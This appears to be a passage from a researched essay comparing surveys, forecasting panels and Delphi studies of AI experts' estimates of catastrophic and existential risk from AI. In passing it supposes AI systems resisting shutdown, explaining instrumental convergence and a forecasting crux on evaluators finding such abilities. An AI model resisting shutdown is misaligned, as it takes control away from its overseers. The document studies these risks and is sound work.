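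The first two reasons are good if people have a definite probability in mind. The third is weaker because, as Grace and colleagues point out, worry may lead people to think about the subject. None of the three applies to a researcher who had never formed an estimate and picked 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The format of the question could easily determine that person's answer. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the public is, but it would take a test to find out how much a list of unlikely events would have lowered their answers.

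Some critics doubt that even a carefully chosen number would be very useful. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Dietterich said that few respondents would have analyzed the risk carefully. He is surely right, since most people spent about 15 minutes on a survey that covered dozens of other subjects, and nobody had to justify an answer.

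Grace largely agrees that the figures are rough, and recommends more careful study before anyone acts on the exact numbers. But she argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments have to guess about the future of AI anyway, and that it is better to hear the guesses of many well-informed people than to rely on the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She also says that people often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the survey proved them wrong. She is right about that whether the median is 2, 5 or 10 percent, but choosing a policy by weighing its drawbacks against a 5 percent risk would require far more reliable data.

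### How current the answers are

These opinions all date from October 2023. As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes, AI capabilities have advanced considerably since then, and researchers' expectations can change fast. The date by which researchers expected a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years in the following fourteen months or so, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

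The earlier surveys don't support a simple link between a closer expected date and higher estimates of the danger. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved closer, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent and the median stayed at 5 percent.

AI researchers may have become more cautious about the pace of development. In 2023 Grace's team asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 percent chose slower progress while 39 percent chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The figures don't measure how far opinion has moved, because the two surveys asked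 different questions and a researcher could want to restrain the most advanced systems while welcoming faster progress elsewhere.

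## Surveys asking AI researchers what worries them

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 3.4 percent of the answers named existential risk. The probabilities in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI don't show how much extinction worries researchers compared with everything else AI might do.

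The same people could have produced both this result and the one from a survey in which the median researcher gave extinction or something similar a 5 percent chance. The results appear to conflict because the two questions measure different things.

### One open question

The London team drew its sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, listed their 165,226 authors, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This group is broader than the one Grace's team invited and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

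The team analysed answers from 4,260 people. Of these, 71 percent had a PhD, 77 percent worked at a university or research organisation, and 75 percent said their job mostly involved AI. They worked in 92 countries, although the survey was only in English.

The open question got 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team cut down to 51 codes. Each answer could then receive up to three codes. The table gives the most common codes and those most closely related to existential risk.

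| Code | What the answers were about | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People using AI to do harm on purpose | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values or under human control | 4.0% |
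| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Nothing | No worries | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | People losing agency or meaning | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but its rank depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Existential risk and the four codes closest to it (alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment) add up to 12 percent, more than malicious use. That total overstates how many people fear a catastrophe, because some answers had more than one of these codes and some concerned present-day systems, like the worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share our interests. Merging malicious use with misuse would also produce a much larger category, of up to 20.5 percent.

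Other codes may include unstated fears of catastrophe. Someone who wrote "malicious use" could have meant email scams or engineered plagues. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's main coder writes that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind, and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the codes.

### Was the response rate 7.6 percent or 4 percent?

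O'Donovan and colleagues give their survey's response rate as 7.6 percent. Grace compares the survey with her own in the AI Impacts FAQ and gives the rate as 4 percent, because she counts a different group of people.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

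Grace's survey had a response rate of about 15 percent counting people who didn't finish, and 14 percent counting only those who reached the end. The most comparable figures for the London survey are 7.6 and 5.3 percent. Grace's response rate was two to three times as high, probably in part because her survey paid people and the London survey didn't.

Grace also objects that the London team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. According to the paper, the team kept only those from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. Taken literally, this means 1,058 people finished the survey without consenting, which is strange, and the paper doesn't explain it.

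Few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, even allowing for these limitations. In the survey, 3.4 percent did. If such researchers were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be 6.6 percent. If they were twice as likely to reply, it would be 1.7 percent.

### How 3 percent and 5 percent fit together

Lena, a hypothetical machine translation researcher, thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or something comparable. She is also almost certain that AI-generated fake news will distort the next election in her country, and this worries her most.

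Grace's survey would record Lena's probability of extinction as 5 percent, the same as the median, while the London survey would code her top worry as misinformation. If every AI researcher answered as Lena does, the median probability of extinction would still be 5 percent, but none would name existential risk as their top worry.

A person's top worry is therefore very weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. The 96.6 percent who named something else could all have put the chance of extinction at zero, or at 20 percent.

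The London survey illustrates this. Besides the open question, it gave researchers a list of ways AI could harm people's lives and let them tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77 percent ticked misinformation and fake news. Only 8.8 percent named it in answer to the open question. Since most researchers had ticked misinformation as a harm, the second figure doesn't show that nine in ten were unconcerned about it. The subtitle of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", draws this kind of conclusion about existential risk. The article itself is more careful and says that 3 percent were *most* worried about it.

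A good reply to all this is that Lena's views are inconsistent. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million deaths on average. Someone who believed that should surely worry about it more than about fake news. If so, the London result is a sign that many researchers who answer 5 percent don't mean it or haven't thought about what it implies.

That may be true of some of them. But people don't usually worry in proportion to probability times harm. They worry about what is close, what is likely, and what they might be able to do something about, and Lena's 5 percent has no deadline and includes outcomes short of extinction. The London answers fit this explanation too. Even among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, only 5 percent gave answers about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of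 those who didn't. To find out whether the 5 percent probability is a considered belief, someone would have to ask the same researchers both questions and have them explain their answers.

### The argument against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys like Grace's ask the wrong question. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction assumes their expertise lets them predict the future, and that the resulting number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The question also, they say, keeps respondents from saying that some other risk matters more.

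The first point is fair, and Grace concedes much of it by calling the answers guesses. The second is a fair criticism of the headlines but less so of the survey. A median hides disagreement only if people ignore the rest of the distribution, which Grace and colleagues published, and the spread of answers is one of their main findings. Asking for only one worry also leaves out information. The London data include neither Lena's 5 percent nor her second-greatest worry.

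On the third point, the London survey has an advantage because it asked an open question, which can turn up concerns that nobody thought to list. Grace's team asked about 11 worrying scenarios that the team had chosen. In the London survey, 5.1 percent of researchers named hype, and 1 percent worried that progress in AI would slow down.

The London team goes further than its data when it concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. The team didn't define AGI or set a deadline, so some of the 51 percent may have had something modest or very distant in mind. The paper also cites a smaller survey, in which 76 percent of 475 people belonging to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches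 was unlikely to produce AGI. Even so, it is odd to conclude that researchers see AI as normal when half of them agree that AGI is inevitable. As Tech Brew points out, the team's survey also predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Each team's outlook helps to explain what it emphasises, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. AI Impacts has a longstanding interest in existential risk, and its best-known number is about extinction. The London project's best-known number is about how few people mention extinction. That project belonged to a publicly funded British programme on giving the public a voice in AI, and first reported its results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Its 2026 paper presents the 3 percent as a corrective to the field of AI safety.

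### Seeing large risks and larger benefits

The London team also reports that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. This combines the 54 percent who saw more benefits with the 33 percent who saw about equal amounts of each. Another 9 percent saw more risks, so the same method would give 42 percent who thought the risks outweighed or balanced the benefits.

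Researchers who see a favourable balance may still think the risks are large. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group those with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, at 40.9 percent, was ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. These scientists could easily belong to the 87 percent. Another 28.8 percent were in a group the study calls ambiguous, 20.6 percent were positive, 9.5 percent were sceptical, and almost nobody was indifferent.

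Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 119 academic AI experts to rate the likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value of possible developments, from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. When experts judged whether a development was good or bad, they gave its risk about a third as much weight as its benefit. Each expert rated 15 of the 71 developments, so each development received only about 25 ratings. The study is therefore better evidence of this general tendency than of how experts view any single danger.

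### Agreeing with a statement

Other surveys have asked about catastrophe without asking for a numerical estimate. The earliest, in May and June 2022, covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) analyses answers from 327 people who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main venues, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified.

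Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It drew them from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, including trade events and two leading conferences on AI ethics. This partly addresses Mitchell's complaint that Grace's survey left out the ethics conferences. Pew didn't weight the answers because it had no reliable figures on the makeup of the profession, and it warns that the results represent only the people who replied.

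*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the smallest survey, with 111 respondents and a response rate of about 10 percent. Most of the people Field emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also invited PhD students, personal contacts, and AI safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

The results range from 3 to 77 percent, depending on the question.

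| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | 47% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Existential risk is what worries them most | 3.4% |
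| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | AI is very or extremely likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% |
| Field, published 2025 | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Field, published 2025 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |

Someone with a fixed opinion could agree with some of these statements and reject others. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent might call it plausible and think that colleagues should be concerned, but would fall below the 10 percent threshold and not call it very likely. In Field's survey, at least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with both statements, because 77 percent agreed with one and 43 percent with the other. They presumably think that the risk deserves attention and that some people exaggerate it, which is a sensible position.

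The 36 percent in the 2022 survey is the hardest figure to interpret. "Plausible" could mean a chance of one in three or one in a thousand. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the question had described something milder than all-out nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think the figure understates how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Others objected to the phrase about AI making decisions, since people decide how to build and use it. The survey offered no neutral answer, and the percentage excludes those who called the question ill-posed or declined to take a side. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, and Americans were heavily overrepresented.

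The results also depend on who responds. In the 2022 survey, 46 percent of women agreed with the statement about catastrophe, ten points more than respondents overall. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. The published total was 56 percent, but it would have been about 50 percent if the sample had included equal numbers of men and women.

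Michael and colleagues also asked researchers to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. On average, they guessed that 47 percent would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Their guesses were much more accurate on whether AGI should be an important concern for the field, where they correctly expected their peers to be divided. A consensus gap can therefore exist within a profession, and asking a few well-connected researchers what their field thinks is a poor substitute for a survey.

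### Do sceptics know the arguments?

To find out why experts disagree about AI risk, Field tested whether they were familiar with the ideas behind the worry. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field writes in the abstract that just 21 percent had heard of the term, but in the results, 21 percent is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

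Respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Safety researchers alone could explain much of this correlation. They know the vocabulary because of their job, and when asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics.

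Even among other researchers, encountering the arguments could make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to look for the arguments. The same is true of the similar pattern in Grace's survey.

In an experiment within Field's survey, respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated their agreement with the same statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If sceptics just hadn't met the arguments, the warnings should have raised their concern more than the magazine article did. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no clear difference between the texts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected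 only a large effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes also teaches people much less than studying the field would.

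## Forecasting panels and Delphi studies of AI risk

Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) mostly answered quickly and didn't have to give reasons. To get more considered forecasts, other researchers have picked participants individually, had them write down their reasons, questioned them again in later rounds, and sometimes paid them for accuracy. If experts disagree about AI risk because they answer in haste or haven't heard the other side's arguments, these methods should bring their answers closer together.

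### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and 80 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams over four stages, refining their forecasts and the written arguments behind them. The institute offered prizes for good arguments.

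Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. This method rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast. It gives them a reason to think hard about distant events, but they can score well by predicting the other participants' forecasts and still be wrong about the future.

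| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

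Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, so they at least don't seem to have used a few percent to mean "unlikely", as some survey respondents may have done.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped to produce consensus estimates by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. The attempt failed, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

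Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they would not be proved wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years, and overestimated how much long-range risk others saw. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects danger from machines that don't exist yet would forecast the same way.

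The debate may also have been poor. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Other commenters pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore probably not typical of people who study these threats.

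Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' median was then six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without the assumption.

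Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and closer contact, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, reports the results.

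The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

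Participants sceptical of AI risk and participants concerned about it forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small movement came from persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

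Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act on their own, such as resisting shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

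The two groups were much closer on a broader question, which asked how likely AI is to cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being. The median was 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned group. The dispute about 2100 is therefore partly about how soon harm could come and how severe it would be. But the broader question changed both the period and the range of outcomes, so the answers don't show which change mattered more.

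The remaining disagreement was about how to reason about unprecedented events. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

Unlike experts who haven't yet compared notes, both sides knew the arguments, and they still disagreed about the size of the risk. Pooling their answers wouldn't create a consensus. With 11 people in each camp, the median would fall in the gap between the two camps' estimates, and adding two more sceptics would pull it down to the sceptics' end of that gap. Several sceptics nonetheless thought their own figures were worryingly high, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

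### Scoring the early forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. They forecast how language models would score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading, and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. AI reached gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

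In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same order in later forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent progress most, while AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

Superforecasters' errors on the four AI questions are a reason to distrust their expectations about AI capabilities, but a weaker reason to distrust their low estimates of extinction, which also depend on whether capable AI would try to kill people and could succeed. Even when they assumed very capable AI by 2070, their median estimate was only 1 percent. The four questions were also closely related, so one surprise about the speed of progress could have made all four forecasts wrong.

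Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended existing trends, but taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results so far are no basis for trusting one group's estimate for 2100 over the other's. More questions will resolve in 2030.

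### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks a standing group new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a selected group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Researchers can put the same question to the same people again, so they can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responded. The panel first repeated a question in its eighth wave, on AI's impact on society by 2040, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

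The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. As in the tournament, a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

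| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow to that size, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

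The experts' 10 percent forecast assumes rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that their medians without a scenario were 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These are nearer to the slow-progress figures, which suggests that the typical expert thought rapid progress less likely than not. It is harder to say how likely they thought it was, because in the first wave the panelists predicted which scenario their fellow panelists would later choose as the best match. The institute at first reported these answers as plain probabilities but corrected this after readers objected, as the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* records.

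The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2050 at 5 percent, compared with the new panel's 2 percent. AI advanced faster between the two forecasts than most of the 2022 experts expected, so the most likely explanation for the lower figure is that the institute recruited different kinds of experts.

Forecasters in the ninth wave also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. On this question, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts, with median estimates of 70 and 62 percent. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

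The two groups agreed on more than this:

- Both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.
- Both expected about two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, as now. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that the total would reach four or more.

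The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts of technical progress on most questions, with experts usually expecting more progress where the groups differed. But people who gave similar numbers often had very different reasons. The shared forecasts of harm concern events on the scale of a plane crash or a very costly hurricane, and a superforecaster can expect such an event while still thinking it extremely unlikely that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

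Precise definitions make it possible to check such forecasts, sometimes with odd results. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting a release, because the models were already out. It will soon be possible to check other forecasts, including those for cybercrime losses. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, and the median expert forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

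The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also covers the panel's views on benefits, and lists a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. A forecaster can expect this gain and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, so quoting only one of these forecasts misrepresents the panel.

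### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Participants in a Delphi study answer in rounds, and they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons before deciding whether to revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts qualified with either two or more years in a relevant role, such as at an AI laboratory or policy institute, or three or more substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

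Saeri and colleagues directly invited 826 people, some recommended by other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

The first round took place in September 2025. In the October and November rounds, participants saw charts of the previous round's ratings along with the comments, and could change their answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination to AI pursuing its own goals. Experts rated severity only for subjects they said they knew, so each risk received between 34 and 163 severity ratings.

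For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10 percent.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
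| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed at 5 percent or more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

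### What counted as a catastrophe

These numbers are so high partly because catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Equating the first two thresholds implies a value of $100,000 per life. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing showed that some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

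Even $100 billion is a low threshold for losses over five years. The forecasting panel's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 with slow AI progress. At that pace, the cumulative total from 2026 would pass $100 billion in 2029. Only part of this would be due to AI, but an expert who added up many separate frauds could reach the "catastrophic" threshold without imagining any single disaster.

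The panel's other forecasts vary greatly with the severity of the event. Its median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. For an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the chance was 25 percent by 2031, or about 16 percent if the first figure assumes that such an event will eventually happen. The Delphi results are close to the forecast for this smaller event, but they are means, which probably makes them higher than medians like the panel's would be.

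The 18 risks also cannot be combined into one overall probability, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps to make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, some catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them this way. They also warn that a small change in the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent line. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, opens with the figure of 18 out of 24 risks and defines "catastrophic" only further down.

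### Agreement or averages?

The study applied a strict test for consensus only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90 percent of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 percent had to match the median. By this test, experts agreed for most risks that AI users are highly vulnerable and that the developers of general-purpose AI are chiefly responsible.

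Agreement was much more common at the top of the scale. When the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent of the ratings passed the test, compared with 14 percent when it was "moderately vulnerable". This is partly because a median of 5, the highest rating, means that at least half the experts chose it, which is already close to the 60 percent requirement. A median of 3 can occur even when most experts chose 1 or 5.

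For severity, the team reported averages without setting a criterion for consensus. Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals. When all participants named their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of lists. After three rounds, the experts substantially agreed on who should act but not on how likely a catastrophe is.

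### Choosing the people chooses the number

Leaders in the safety field give far higher estimates than most of these groups. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees beforehand to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, which was also the median among AI researchers in ESPAI.

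The question covered every cause, not just AI, and some respondents didn't regard disempowerment as necessarily bad. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent. But the main reason for the high figure is surely who attended. People seldom build a career on reducing a risk they consider negligible, so a poll of those who have would give a high median whether the danger was large or small. Their expertise may still make them right, but the poll can't establish that, and it doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general.

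Close agreement can be just as uninformative, as an experiment with language models shows. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers.

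The models' answers show the usual signs of something like a consensus, but Kauk concludes that they are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models were trained on much the same text, including published polls of experts, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates, so the models weren't all repeating one number. The higher estimates could reflect better reasoning or differences in training, but the study's results can't be used to determine which.

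In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of language models' forecasts of catastrophic risk, arguing that the best models approach superforecasters in accuracy. That accuracy was measured on questions with known answers, and in the tournament, accuracy on such questions was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risk. To the extent that the models' forecasts reflect the expert surveys, adding them to the experts' own forecasts would count some opinions twice.

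## Telling the public what AI experts think

Most people hear what AI experts think from open letters, campaigners and the press, which rarely include the share of experts who hold the view described. Most people never see an expert survey or a forecasting panel's report.

### Lists of signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

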